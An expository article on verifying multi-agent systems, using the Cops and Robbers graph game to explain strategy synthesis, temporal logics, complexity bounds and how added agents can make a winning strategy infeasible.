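# Verifying systems of many interacting agents, and how adding agents can make a strategy infeasible

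## What does it mean to verify a system of several agents?

In computer science, verifying a system means proving that it meets its specification. Unlike testing, which runs the system on some inputs, a proof must cover every input and every order of events. An agent is anything that chooses moves, such as a robot on a warehouse floor, a program on a shared network, or a player in a game. In a multi-agent system, some agents cooperate, others may work against them, and the outcome depends on all their choices together. Verifying such a system means proving what a given group of agents can guarantee, whatever the others do.

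Adding agents usually makes the proof harder because each one multiplies the number of joint positions. Under some rules, it also removes a guarantee that the smaller group had. Both effects are easiest to study in a small game with exact rules, and graph theorists have had a suitable one for decades.

### Cops and Robbers

In this game a team of cops chases one robber on a graph, a set of points (vertices), some of which are joined by lines (edges). *Cops and Robbers is EXPTIME-complete* (Kinnersley, 2013) gives the classic rules. The cops choose their starting vertices, and then the robber chooses one. In each round every cop either waits or moves along one edge, and then the robber does the same. Several cops may stand on one vertex. Both sides can see the graph, all the positions and all the moves so far. The cops win if any cop ever stands on the robber's vertex, and the robber wins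 by evading capture forever.

Bonato's *A new prehistory of Cops and Robbers* traces the game to two independent origins, a French thesis by Quilliot in 1978 and a paper by Nowakowski and Winkler in 1983. Both studied the game with a single cop. Aigner and Fromme's *A Game of Cops and Robbers* (1984) extended the game to any number of cops.

Some vocabulary from this game also applies to much larger systems. The arena is the graph on which the agents move. A configuration is the position of every agent at one moment, together with whose turn it is. The cops form a team, and the robber is their opponent. *Some Game Theoretic Remarks on Two-Player Generalized Cops and Robbers Games* (Kehagias and Konstantinidis, 2020) states explicitly that one player moves all the cops, however many there are. The game therefore has two players, and no cop has to guess what another will do. Real teams often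 lack this kind of central control.

The cop number of a graph G, c(G), is the smallest number of cops that can guarantee catching the robber on G, however the robber plays. It is at least 1 and at most the number of vertices, since a cop on every vertex leaves the robber nowhere to start. *Domain Design for the Cops and Robbers Problem* (2026) finds c(G) by checking whether a team of fixed size k can win, and raising k until the answer is yes.

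### Checking, deciding and building

A strategy is a rule that gives a team its next move after every possible history of play. A plan for the cops that covers only the robber's likely moves is therefore not a strategy. A strategy is winning if it meets the goal whatever the opponent does, so one that catches the robber only when the robber makes a mistake is not winning.

Three different tasks are called verification, or something close to it. The simplest is to check an existing strategy. For example, a cop might chase a robber around a square arena, with four vertices in a ring, by stepping clockwise on every turn. This rule fixes the cop's moves, so we only have to check the robber's possible moves. A robber who starts on the opposite corner and also steps clockwise every turn is never caught, which is a counterexample to the strategy. Computer scientists call this kind of check model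 checking when it is automated, the strategy and its surroundings form a model, and the goal is a formula.

The counterexample rules out the clockwise rule, but a cleverer rule might still work. Realizability is the decision problem of whether any winning strategy exists. Synthesis goes further and constructs one. Fishell, Rodríguez and Santolucito (2025) make the same distinction in *Research Vision* and apply both ideas to their own chase game, whose movement rules are stricter than the classic ones.

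Finkbeiner's *Synthesis of Reactive Systems* traces the link between games and ordinary software to a problem that the logician Alonzo Church posed in 1957. Büchi and Landweber solved it in 1969 by treating it as a game between two players. One player is the system under construction, which chooses outputs. The other is the environment, meaning everything the designer does not control, which chooses inputs. A winning strategy for the system player is then a program that meets the specification. Checking whether such a program exists, known as checking realizability, is also useful on its own, because a specification that no program can meet is a mistake that engineers want to find before they start building.

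None of the three tasks can fix a badly specified goal. Finkbeiner's running example is an arbiter, a circuit that shares one resource between two clients. The specification requires that the circuit never grant both clients access at once and that it eventually grant every request. A circuit that ignores all requests and alternates grants between the clients satisfies both requirements. If the designer wanted grants only after requests, the specification should have included that.

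When a single agent is alone in its arena, we only need to check that it has one route to the goal, because there are no opponent's choices to allow for. There are also no teammates whose moves must fit with the agent's own.

### Stating the goal

Specifications mix two basic kinds of requirement, and the arbiter has one of each. A safety property requires that something bad, such as a double grant, never happens. A liveness property requires that something good, such as an answer to a request, eventually happens. The distinction comes from Leslie Lamport's work in the 1970s, and Alpern and Schneider defined liveness precisely in *Defining Liveness* (1985).

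Alpern and Schneider treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as a set of such sequences. A property P is a safety property if every execution that violates it reaches a point after which no continuation can satisfy P. It is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states can be continued in a way that satisfies P. They also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

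Computer scientists commonly write such goals in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced for specifying systems that run without end. An LTL formula is true or false of one infinite play. Let "Caught" be true in exactly the configurations where a cop is on the robber's vertex, and let ¬ mean "not". The four operators then have these meanings.

- **G**, always: G ¬Caught holds if no cop ever stands on the robber's vertex.
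- **F**, eventually: F Caught holds if at some moment a cop does.
- **X**, next: X Caught holds if the very next configuration is a capture.
- **U**, until: ¬Caught U CopInMiddle holds if a cop reaches the middle vertex at some point and the robber stays free up to then.

The last formula combines a safety goal (the robber stays free in the meantime) with a liveness goal (the cop arrives).

Every play satisfies exactly one of G ¬Caught, the robber's goal, and F Caught, the cops' goal. The same chase is therefore a safety game for the robber and a reachability game for the cops. Reachability is the simplest kind of liveness goal, in which a player tries to get to one of a given set of configurations. In general, either kind of game turns into the other when the players swap roles, as *Reachability and Safety Games under TSO Semantics* (2024) states, so one algorithm works for both sides.

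Classifying F Caught as a liveness property also does not guarantee capture. Alpern and Schneider's definition requires only that any unfinished chase could still end in capture, which is true on the square because the robber could blunder. Whether a cop can force the capture depends on the arena.

### Working backwards from capture

*Characterizations and algorithms for generalized Cops and Robbers games* (Bonato and MacGillivray, 2017) describes an algorithm that determines whether the cops can win by working backwards from the end of the game. It first labels every captured configuration 0 and every other configuration ∞, then goes through the configurations repeatedly, updating their labels. On the cops' turn, the new label is 1 plus the smallest label among the configurations they can move to. On the robber's turn, it is 1 plus the largest. The algorithm stops when a pass changes nothing.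 In Kehagias and Konstantinidis's more careful version, a label no longer changes once it is finite.

Taking the smallest label corresponds to "some move", and taking the largest corresponds to "every move". When the cops are to move, a configuration is won for them if some move leads to a configuration already won. When the robber is to move, it is won for the cops only if every move he has, including waiting, leads to a configuration already won. The set of configurations with finite labels grows with each pass, but it must eventually stop growing because there are finitely many configurations. *Generalised Reachability Games Revisited* (2025) calls the final set the attractor of the target, which is the set of all starting points from which a player can force a visit to the target.

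The first example is a path of three vertices, 1–2–3, with one cop. The cop and the robber can each be at any of the three vertices, and it can be either player's turn, so there are 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 configurations.

| Pass | Configurations added | Why the cop can force capture |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Both on the same vertex, either side to move (6) | The robber is already caught |
| 1 | Cop to move, robber on an adjacent vertex (4) | The cop steps onto the robber |
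| 2 | Robber to move, cop on 2, robber at an end (2) | The robber can only wait next to the cop or walk into the cop |
| 3 | Cop to move, the two at opposite ends (2) | The cop steps to vertex 2 |
| 4 | Robber to move, cop at an end, robber elsewhere (4) | Every robber move leads to a configuration already added |

That accounts for all 18, so a fifth pass adds nothing, and the cop wins from every position. Each position's label is the number of the pass that added it. This is also the total number of moves, by both sides, until capture when both play optimally.

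The players still have to choose where to start. By Bonato and MacGillivray's test, the cops win the whole game if they have a starting position from which every reply by the robber gives a finite label. Here the cop can win from any vertex. From the middle, the cop catches the robber on the first move. From an end, with the robber at the other end, it takes three moves: the cop goes to the middle, the robber makes any move, and the cop captures him.

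Now close the ring. On a cycle of four vertices one cop and one robber have 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 configurations, and 8 of them are captures. The first pass adds the 8 in which it is the cop's turn and the robber is on an adjacent vertex. The second pass adds nothing. A robber who is next to the cop and has the move can step away to the corner opposite the cop, and a robber who is already there can wait. With the two on opposite corners and the cop to move, the cop can wait or step next to the robber, and neither leads to a configuration in the set. So the algorithm stops with 16 configurations labelled ∞, and wherever the cop starts, the robber can choose the opposite corner and begin in one of them. The outcomes agree with the examples of the graph theorist Hahn, who lists paths among the graphs on which one cop wins and cycles among those on which one cop does not. (A ring of three has to be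 an exception, since every vertex there is next to every other.)

In both examples the labels provide the strategy as well as the verdict, so one computation covers both realizability and synthesis. On the path, the cop always moves to the smallest label available, and the label falls with every move until it reaches 0. On the cycle, the robber always moves to a configuration labelled ∞, and no move by the cop leads out of that set. These are the two standard forms of proof that Alpern and Schneider mention. A liveness proof uses a quantity that cannot keep falling forever, and a safety proof uses an invariant, which is a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves.

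Because the cop has no winning strategy on the cycle, for each cop strategy the robber has some reply that escapes it. But the reply might differ each time, and a robber who does not know the cop's plan could not pick the right one. Showing that a single robber strategy escapes every cop strategy takes a further proof. Kehagias and Konstantinidis point out that writers on the game often pass over this step, and they prove that from every configuration, either the cops have a strategy that beats all robbers or the robber has a strategy that beats all cops. So if one side has no winning strategy, the other side is guaranteed one. *Games on Graphs* (2024) gives the corresponding theorem for reachability games in general.

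Kehagias and Konstantinidis also prove two results that make such guarantees easier to use. First, if the cops can win at all, they can win within a fixed number of moves, rather than just eventually. Second, the winning side does not need to remember earlier moves. Kinnersley (2017) observes in *Bounds on the Length of a Game of Cops and Robbers* that only the current configuration matters.

Only simple goals allow that convenience. A courier that must keep visiting both ends of the three-vertex path has to remember, whenever it is in the middle, which end it visited last. Goals like this need stronger algorithms than the one above. According to Finkbeiner, the games that arise from the usual specification logics are still solvable, and the winner needs only finite memory.

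The backward algorithm also works with more than one cop. With two, a configuration lists three positions instead of two, and the passes run as before. On the four-vertex cycle, two cops can start on opposite corners, where every vertex either holds a cop or is next to one, and they catch the robber on their first move. The cop number of that cycle is therefore 2. Under the classic rules, an extra cop can start on the same vertex as another cop and copy her every move, so whenever k cops have a winning strategy, k + 1 cops have one too. This argument fails under a rule of exclusive occupancy, which forbids cops from sharing a vertex.

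## Why does each added agent make verification harder?

Under the classic rules, an extra cop never hurts the team, but proving that the team wins takes more computation because the backward algorithm has more configurations to label and more joint moves to try from each one. The opponent adds separate work, because a winning strategy needs an answer to every move the opponent could make.

### Configurations

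With n vertices, k cops and one robber, there are at most n^(k+1) ways to place the pieces, as Kinnersley notes. Recording whose turn it is doubles this number. A 10 by 10 grid has 100 vertices, so two cops and a robber have 100³ = 1,000,000 placements. Each added piece multiplies this by 100, so five cops and a robber have a trillion.

Fishell and colleagues give the same figure of 1,000,000 for two cops and a robber, but their printed formula, (N+M)^(C+R) for an N by M grid with C cops and R robbers, gives 20³ = 8,000. The plus sign is presumably a slip, since (NM)^(C+R) gives their figure. They also call a game of this size far beyond any current engine for LTL synthesis. They are referring to a direct encoding, which writes the arena into the LTL formula itself, and the time for LTL synthesis can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. A million configurations is a modest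 number for the backward algorithm, which takes the arena as a graph.

Restricting where the cops may stand hardly changes the count. Forbidding two cops from sharing a vertex removes only 10,000 of the million placements. Treating the cops as interchangeable, so that only the number on each vertex matters, helps more. Ten cops on 100 vertices then have about 4 × 10^13 placements instead of 10^20, still far too many to list.

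### Joint moves

An agent that can stay put or step to any of the eight surrounding squares has nine choices. A team of k such agents has 9^k joint moves in each step, which is 81 for two agents, 59,049 for five and about 3.5 billion for ten. If each agent can only stay put or move in four directions, the team has 5^k joint moves, which is smaller but also grows exponentially.

The usual way to handle a team of agents is to treat it as a single agent on a larger graph. *Cops against a cheating robber* (2024) does this for k cops. Each vertex of the larger graph stands for a placement of all k cops, and an edge joins two placements if the cops can get from one to the other in a single turn. The algorithm for one cop then works for k. But if the original graph has n vertices, the larger one has n^k, and Bonato and MacGillivray put the time to build it at O(n^(2k)), meaning at most a constant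 times n^(2k).

Under the classic rules we can avoid most of this by moving the cops one at a time. The robber stands still during the cops' turn, so splitting that turn into k single steps does not change who wins. Each of the k stages has at most n^(k+1) placements with at most n moves from each, for a total of about k × n^(k+2). That matches the running time of the best known algorithm, which *Parameterized Analysis of the Cops and Robber Problem* (2023) credits to Petr and colleagues. For five cops on 100 vertices it is 5 × 10^14 steps, compared with 10^20 just to build the larger graph. If cops may not share a vertex, the algorithm also has to track who has already moved, because a cop may want to step onto a vertex that a teammate is leaving in the same turn.

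The exponent still grows with the number of cops, and a cleverer algorithm is unlikely to change that. *Fine-grained Lower Bounds on Cops and Robbers* (Brandt, Pettie and Uitto, 2018) proves that deciding whether g cops can win on a graph with N vertices takes roughly N^g time in the worst case. The proof assumes the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is roughly the claim that no algorithm for logical satisfiability does much better than trying every assignment. The bound holds even on graphs with relatively few edges, so it does not depend on each cop having many possible moves.

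### Alternating choices

If the robber followed a fixed route that the cops knew, the cops would only need to find one path through the configurations. Even with exponentially many configurations, this search needs little memory because it can work with a few of them at a time. If the robber can move freely, the claim to prove has the form "there is a cop move such that, for every robber move, there is a cop move such that...", and so on until capture.

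That chain can be very long. With one cop, a winning game on n vertices takes at most about n rounds. But for any fixed k of at least 2, Kinnersley constructed graphs on which k cops can win but need a number of rounds that grows at least as fast as n^k. Writing out every possible sequence of moves in such a game is infeasible. The backward algorithm instead stores one label for each configuration, so the computation it needs depends on the number of configurations rather than the number of possible sequences.

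Adding unlimited alternation to a polynomial-memory search changes the class of problems it can solve from PSPACE to EXPTIME. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input, and EXPTIME is the class it can solve in exponential time. Most researchers believe that EXPTIME is larger than PSPACE.

### Kinnersley's theorem

Kinnersley proved in 2013 that deciding whether k cops can win on a graph, given both the graph and k as input, is EXPTIME-complete. This means that the problem is in EXPTIME and is at least as hard as every other problem there. Some problems in EXPTIME are proven to have no polynomial-time algorithm, so this one has none that works for all graphs and team sizes. Unlike most hardness results, this one does not depend on an unproved assumption.

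Despite the theorem, the problem can be solved in polynomial time when the team size k is fixed. If k is always 2, for example, there are at most n³ placements, so the backward algorithm takes polynomial time. According to *Cops against a cheating robber*, Berarducci and Intrigila were the first to show this for every fixed k. When k is part of the input, it can grow with the graph, so n^(k+1) is no longer a polynomial, and counting placements shows only that exponential time is enough.

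Showing that exponential time is also necessary took much longer. Goldstein and Reingold conjectured it in 1995, after proving it for directed graphs and for games in which the input fixes the starting positions. Nobody had shown that the original game was even NP-hard until 2010. Mamino later proved it PSPACE-hard, using a variant in which cops cannot make a capture along certain "protected" edges.

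Kinnersley further restricted Mamino's variant by allowing only one cop to move per turn. The hard part was building a graph on which an ordinary team, whose cops can all move at once, gains nothing from this freedom. The graph includes k extra vertices, all adjacent to each other, and each needs a cop in a particular group of vertices to guard it. If the cops break formation, they leave one of the extra vertices unguarded, and the robber can move there and wait until they return to formation. The cops therefore have to play as if only one of them could move at a time, and Kinnersley encoded a known EXPTIME-complete problem in that restricted game.

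These are specially built graphs, and other arenas can be easy. On any tree, for example, a single cop wins. Finding the cop number may also take less time than n^(k+1) suggests, because large teams may never be necessary. Meyniel's conjecture is that on the order of √N cops are enough on any connected graph with N vertices. Brandt and colleagues showed that, if it is true, the cop number can be computed in 2^(O(√N log N)) time, which is roughly the number of placements for a team of that size. They also proved a nearly matching lower bound of 2^(Ω(√N)), meaning an exponent at least proportional to √N, under a weaker version of their assumption about satisfiability.

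### What a coalition can enforce

An LTL formula describes one play, so it cannot express that the cops have a strategy. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) can. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (2002), define formulas such as

⟨⟨Cop1, Cop2⟩⟩ F Caught

which is true if the two cops have strategies that together guarantee a capture, whatever all the other agents do. The agents inside the double brackets are the coalition. In ATL, each coalition comes with exactly one temporal operator, such as F or G. The larger logic ATL\* allows any LTL formula in that place. The courier that must keep visiting both ends of a path needs an ATL\* formula:

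⟨⟨Courier⟩⟩ (G F AtLeftEnd ∧ G F AtRightEnd)

Here G F means "again and again, forever", and ∧ means "and". Both logics assume for now that every agent sees the whole configuration.

In Cops and Robbers, one side always has a winning strategy. That guarantee no longer holds in these models, because agents may move at the same time. For example, if two agents each pick 0 or 1 simultaneously, and the first wants the numbers to match while the second wants them to differ, neither can force the result it wants. Laroussinie, Markey and Oreiby (2008) point out in *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of ATL* that proving a coalition has no winning strategy therefore does not prove that its opponents have one.

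Checking an ATL formula uses the same backward method as before, with the coalition's joint moves in place of the cops'. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman showed that the time this takes is proportional to the length of the formula times the number of transitions. Each added agent multiplies the number of transitions from a state by the number of moves that agent has there. With ten agents and nine moves each, a single state has about 3.5 billion transitions.

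Designers rarely list the outcome of every joint move. Instead, they write rules such as "if agent 1 goes left and agent 2 waits, the next state is s". Laroussinie and colleagues showed that even one backward step is then hard, because the algorithm has to search, without such a list, for a joint move that works against every combination of replies. If the designer writes the system as a small program, the states aren't listed either, and verification becomes harder still, as *No big deal* (2012) explains.

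| Logic | Description of the system | Cost of model checking |
|---|---|---|
| ATL | All transitions listed | Proportional to transitions × formula length |
| ATL | States listed, transitions given by rules | Δ₃ᴾ-complete: polynomial time if each "some move beats every reply" question counts as one step |
| ATL | A small program | Exponential time |
| ATL\* | All transitions listed | Complete for doubly exponential time |

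The time needed to check an ATL\* formula grows double exponentially with the formula's length, because the algorithm must first turn the formula into an automaton, a machine that tracks how much of the goal a play has met. When the formula is short, the number of agents can still be the larger problem.

*No big deal* also proposes shrinking the table of transitions by grouping interchangeable agents into roles. The next state then depends only on how many agents in each role choose each action. Twenty agents with two actions each have 1,048,576 joint moves, but only 21 possible counts if they share a role. If the number of roles stays fixed, the model does not grow exponentially with the number of agents. This does not work if the next state depends on which agent did what, as when each robot carries its own parcel.

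### How large tables distort the results

Rajasekaran and Vardi argue in *Modeling Concurrent Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) that explicit tables have also caused confusion in the theory. If each of k agents has at least two actions, the table needs at least 2^k rows for every state. Complexity theorists measure running time against the size of the input, which here is the table, so an algorithm that takes time exponential in the number of agents can count as polynomial.

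They demonstrate this by asking whether there is an equilibrium in which a given set of agents, and nobody else, reach their goals. An equilibrium is a combination of strategies where no agent that misses its goal could reach it by changing only its own strategy. This problem is complete for polynomial time when the system is described by a full table, but EXPTIME-complete when a Boolean circuit computes the next state instead. Only the description of the system differs between the two cases.

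Rajasekaran and Vardi also describe a "model gap" in earlier work. Researchers would prove an upper bound on a problem's difficulty for systems where all agents act at once, but prove the matching lower bound only for turn-based systems, where one agent acts at a time and the table can be small. Combining these bounds gives a completeness result that may hold for neither kind of system. Their main example is a 2015 result by Bouyer and colleagues, who classed a very similar equilibrium problem as NP-complete. Once Rajasekaran and Vardi accounted for the size of the table, they could solve the general version in polynomial time.

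The circuit model also fits practice better, since engineers describe a system with a short program rather than a giant table. But it is weaker evidence that adding agents itself makes verification harder. The hardness proofs for circuits need only one or two active agents, with idle ones added to reach the required number, so the difficulty comes mostly from the compact description of the states. In Kinnersley's theorem, by contrast, the input is an ordinary graph with every vertex listed, so the number of configurations grows exponentially only because the team grows.

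The circuit results show how alternation increases complexity. Checking whether a given set of strategies is an equilibrium, a form of model checking, is PSPACE-complete. Deciding whether an equilibrium exists, which is a realizability problem, is EXPTIME-complete.

### What a current tool can check

An engineer cannot tell from worst-case results how long a particular check will take. *ATL\*AS* (Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, 2025) presents the first model checker built specifically for full ATL\*. The tool stores sets of states as binary decision diagrams, which are compact graphs that represent yes-or-no functions, so it does not have to list states one by one. For a formula about endless plays, it turns the goal into an automaton and combines this with the system to make a parity game. Every position in a parity game has a number, and the coalition wins if the smallest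 number that keeps coming up forever is even. For plays that end after finitely many steps, the tool uses a separate method with simpler automata.

On a benchmark with finite plays and a shared counter, a version that listed every state took more than 27 hours for nearly 500,000 states. The version with decision diagrams handled over 3 million states in under an hour and a half. Long formulas were harder to handle than large numbers of states. On a model with only about 1,000 states, the running time began to grow exponentially once the formula nested 12 "eventually" requirements inside each other, and at 19 every program used to build the automaton ran out of resources.

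The test for endless plays compared the tool with MCMAS-SL[1G], an existing checker for a more expressive logic. In this test, several processes compete for one resource, and each must have a strategy that guarantees it never waits forever.

| Processes | States | MCMAS-SL[1G] | ATL\*AS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 0.2 seconds | 0.9 seconds |
| 3 | 21 | 4 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| 4 | 49 | 3.9 minutes | 3.2 seconds |
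| 5 | 113 | 72 minutes | 6.9 seconds |
| 6 | 257 | 16.9 hours | 21.4 seconds |

With six processes, the new tool is about 2,800 times faster, although the paper's text puts the speedup at up to four orders of magnitude. The new tool is faster partly because it handles a simpler logic. The older tool took almost 17 hours on a system with 257 states, so even a system with few states can take a long time to check. The formula also gets longer here because each process adds its own requirement.

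The researchers also modelled an attacker and two defenders on a network of five servers. To guarantee that a server was not compromised at the end of ten steps, the defenders needed a budget of between 10 and 14 units, depending on the rule they used to judge when a server looked suspicious. Checks on models with over a million states finished in under an hour. Real defenders cannot see everything the attacker does, and the model only approximates this by limiting which actions the defenders may take.

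### Splitting the problem

Compositional synthesis avoids building the whole game at the start. Alur, Moarref and Topcu (2018), in *Compositional and symbolic synthesis of reactive controllers for multi-agent systems*, apply it to robots on a grid. In one example, they control three robots while a fourth moves freely. Each controlled robot must avoid the fourth, robots 1 and 2 must avoid each other, and so must robots 2 and 3. On a 10 by 10 grid, four robots have 100 million placements. But each of the five requirements involves only two robots, so it can be treated as a separate game with 10,000 placements, and the five games have 50,000 in total.

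The method works as follows.

1. For each requirement, build a game with only the agents it mentions.
2. Solve each game, and keep every move that is safe instead of choosing one.
3. Combine the solutions, allowing a joint move only if all the small games allow it.
4. Remove the forbidden moves from the small games and solve them again, until nothing changes or one of the games has no winning strategy left.

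Keeping every safe move in step 2 prevents needless conflicts. Suppose robot 2 might dodge the fourth robot by going left or right, but robot 1 blocks the left. If the solver had already committed robot 2 to the left, the combination would fail even though a solution existed. Alur, Moarref and Topcu proved that the method is sound and complete. The method works with safety games, so a goal such as "reach the bottom row" needs a limit on the number of steps.

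The method requires the goal to be a list of requirements that must all hold, and it saves little unless most of them involve only a few agents. The moves available to each agent must also depend only on its own state. A movement rule that bars robots from sharing a vertex violates this condition, because a teammate can make a vertex unavailable. The case study instead makes "no two robots ever share a cell" part of the goal, which adds one requirement for every pair of robots, or 45 for a team of ten. Finally, the controlled agents must cooperate and instantly share everything they observe, because the general problem with several partly informed agents is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves every case.

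With one controlled robot, one uncontrolled robot and a single safety goal, there is nothing to split, and the ordinary centralized method was slightly faster. The results were very different with more robots. These are the times on an 8 by 8 grid with two uncontrolled robots, where the controlled ones had to avoid collisions, stay in formation and reach the bottom row in time:

| Controlled robots | Centralized | Compositional |
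|---|---|---|
| 1 | 106.4 seconds | 0.033 seconds |
| 2 | 10.6 minutes | 14.4 seconds |
| 3 | Out of memory | 12.7 minutes |

Even with the split, going from two controlled robots to three made the computation about 50 times slower, probably because the combined strategy in step 3 still has to cover the positions of all the robots at once.

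## How can adding an agent remove a strategy that worked before?

In the classic game of Cops and Robbers, an extra cop never weakens the team, since she can copy a teammate's moves. But if teammates can get in each other's way, adding agents can leave a team without a winning strategy it had before, which is called the crowding effect.

Fishell and colleagues include a chase game in their proposal for synthesizing team strategies. Three movement rules in the game make it possible for an added agent to remove a strategy that worked before.

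- **Exclusive occupancy:** two agents of the same team may not stand on the same vertex.
- **Must-move:** every agent must leave its vertex on each of its turns.
- **No-swap:** two adjacent teammates may not exchange places in one turn.

Exclusive occupancy is realistic for many systems. *Exclusive Graph Searching* (Blin, Burman and Nisse, 2016) gives the example of robots moving through a network of pipes, where two robots may not fit in one place. Software agents can share a computer, but each uses some of its memory and processing time. In *Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, Stern, Sturtevant and colleagues (2019) review the rules for planning collision-free routes, for instance for warehouse robots. All the earlier work they know of on the standard version of the problem forbids two agents on one vertex, and most search-based planners also forbid swaps. The must-move rule is less common, since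 agents in the standard version may always wait.

Gromovikov, Kinnersley and Seamone (2018) study the must-move rule by itself in *Fully Active Cops and Robbers*. Everyone in their game must move on every turn, but cops may share a vertex, so an extra cop can copy a teammate and causes no crowding. They prove that this game never needs more than twice as many cops as the classic one. The proof replaces each classic cop with a pair on adjacent vertices, who swap places whenever the classic cop would wait, so her vertex stays occupied. The game of Fishell and colleagues forbids swaps, so the proof does not work there.

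That game can have several robbers, and it ends with all of them losing as soon as a cop catches one, although the paper's introduction distinguishes "global" from "individual" survival. Fishell and colleagues claim that extra robbers can make a realizable game unrealizable, and they support this with a figure, not a theorem. They claim only that such cases exist, so one exact example is enough to prove the claim, and a ring of four vertices provides one.

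### Robbers on a ring

In this example, one cop plays on a ring of n vertices, where n is at least 4. The vertices are numbered clockwise from 0 to n − 1, and all three rules apply to everyone. As in the classic game, the cop chooses her vertex first and moves first.

Suppose she starts on vertex 0. She has to step to vertex 1 or vertex n − 1, and she catches any robber standing there. The robbers must therefore be off her vertex and the two next to it before each of her moves. That leaves n − 3 safe vertices, and no two robbers may share one, so at most n − 3 robbers can survive.

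All n − 3 robbers can survive if they always step in the same direction as the cop. Say they fill vertices 2 to n − 2, and she steps clockwise to vertex 1. Each robber also steps clockwise, so they now fill vertices 3 to n − 1. The cop's neighbours, vertices 0 and 2, are both empty. The joint move is legal because every robber has moved, no two have landed on the same vertex, and no two have swapped. Whichever way she steps, each robber keeps the same position relative to her, so the robbers can repeat this forever. The threshold, the largest number of robbers with a winning strategy, is therefore n − 3.

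On a cycle of four vertices, which is the same graph as a 2 by 2 grid without diagonal moves, the only safe place is the corner opposite the cop. A lone robber starts there and survives. A second robber has to start next to the cop, who catches him on her first move, so both robbers lose. Adding the second robber makes a realizable game unrealizable, as Fishell and colleagues claimed.

With five vertices and the cop on 0, vertices 2 and 3 are safe, and two robbers can occupy them. If the cop steps to 1, the robbers step to 3 and 4. If she steps to 4, they step to 1 and 2. A third robber would have to start next to the cop, so three robbers lose.

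The threshold is sensitive to the exact rules.

| Rules | n = 4 | n = 5 | n = 6 | Any n from 4 up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three rules for everyone | 1 | 2 | 3 | n − 3 |
| As above, but robbers may share a vertex | No limit | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| As in the first row, but the cop may wait | 0 | 1 | 2 | n − 4 |
| As in the first row, but no robber may enter a vertex that a teammate is just leaving | 1 | 1 | 2 | n/2 − 1, rounded down |

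If robbers may share a vertex, they can all start on the same safe vertex and move together in the same direction as the cop, so any number of them can survive if one can. Crowding on the ring therefore requires a rule that robbers cannot share a vertex.

Allowing the cop to wait reduces the number of robbers who can evade her by one. On a ring of five vertices, suppose the cop is on 0 and two robbers are on 2 and 3. If she waits, the robbers still have to move. Vertices 1 and 4 are next to her, so both robbers can stay safe only by swapping places, which the no-swap rule forbids. A lone robber can move back and forth between 2 and 3 while she waits, and when she moves, he can step in the same direction around the ring. The threshold therefore falls from two to one. On a ring of four, even a lone robber loses to a cop who waits, because he has to leave the opposite corner and step next to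 her.

The same happens on larger rings. When n − 3 robbers fill every safe vertex and the cop waits, the robber at one end of the row has to step inward. Only his neighbour can take the place he leaves, but that would be a swap, which isn't allowed. With one robber fewer, there is a free vertex at one end of the row, and all the robbers can shift towards it and back for as long as the cop waits.

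The last row of the table covers what Stern and colleagues call a following conflict, in which an agent enters a vertex that another agent occupied one step earlier. Most search-based planners allow this, but some other planners do not. The shift around the ring requires following whenever two robbers are adjacent. If the rules forbid it, none of the robbers' new vertices can be among their old ones. When the cop steps from 0 to 1, both the old and the new vertices lie between 2 and n − 1. These n − 2 vertices must hold both sets without overlap, so there can be at most (n − 2)/2 robbers. Robbers who start on every other vertex reach this limit. On a ring of 100, forbidding following lowers the threshold from 97 to 49. Stern and colleagues warn that papers sometimes leave such assumptions unstated.

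### A grid with room to spare

Under the three rules, the ring's threshold is the number of safe vertices. Every graph has a similar upper limit. If the cop starts on a vertex with d neighbours, the robbers have to avoid that vertex and all d neighbours, so at most n − 1 − d of them survive her first move. Starting on the vertex with the most neighbours makes this limit as low as possible.

Robbers can also lose when there are enough safe vertices for all of them. On a 3 by 3 grid with moves in four directions, the centre has four neighbours, so the ceiling is 9 − 1 − 4 = 4. With the cop in the centre, four robbers can stand safely in the corners. But when she steps onto one of the four side squares, every robber must leave his corner, which leads only to side squares. The robbers now need four separate side squares and only three are free, so at least one has to break a rule or walk into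 the cop, and they lose.

Three robbers can survive by returning to one of these arrangements after every round.

| Cop's position | Robbers' positions |
|---|---|
| Centre | Any three corners |
| A corner | The other three corners |
| A side square | The other three side squares |

In each arrangement, no robber is next to the cop. Wherever she steps, the robbers can reach the arrangement for her new position in one legal move. Suppose she is in the centre, the robbers are in the top left, top right and bottom left corners, and she steps up. The robbers in the top corners step down to the left and right side squares, and the robber in the bottom left corner steps right to the bottom side square. The other cases work similarly, so the threshold is exactly three.

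The fourth robber is lost because of the must-move rule. If the robbers may wait while the cop still has to move, four can survive. When the cop steps up from the centre, the two robbers in the top corners step down and the two in the bottom corners wait. If she then returns to the centre, the top two go back to their corners. If she steps into a top corner instead, the robber below it moves to the centre, and the robber on the other side moves up to the other top corner. The robbers can then return to the earlier arrangement, or a rotation of it, whichever way she leaves the corner.

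Better coordination could not save the fourth robber under the must-move rule, since the counting argument covers every joint move. Similar limits exist without an opponent. *Anonymous Graph Exploration without Collision by Mobile Robots* considers robots that must each keep visiting every vertex of a graph, with at most one robot on a vertex and at most one crossing an edge at a time. It proves an upper bound on the number of robots that holds even if an all-knowing coordinator directs them.

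### Why removing a robber is safe

If every robber must survive, a team that can win can still win after any one robber is removed from the team. The proof covers every graph and any number of cops.

Suppose k robbers have a winning strategy, and remove one of them. The remaining k − 1 play as if he were still there:

1. At the start, they take the vertices that the strategy assigns to them, and note the vertex it assigns to the missing robber.
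2. After each move by the cops, they look up the strategy's next joint move for all k robbers.
3. They make their own parts of that move, and note where the missing robber would have gone.

The k − 1 robbers' moves are legal, because if k robbers can move together without sharing a vertex or swapping places, any k − 1 of them can make the same moves without the other. Their moves are also safe, because the original strategy keeps all k robbers free, including the k − 1 who are really playing.

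The argument could still fail only if a cop stepped onto the vertex where the missing robber is supposed to be. She could then make the same step in the game with k robbers and catch him, which is impossible because the strategy for k robbers is winning.

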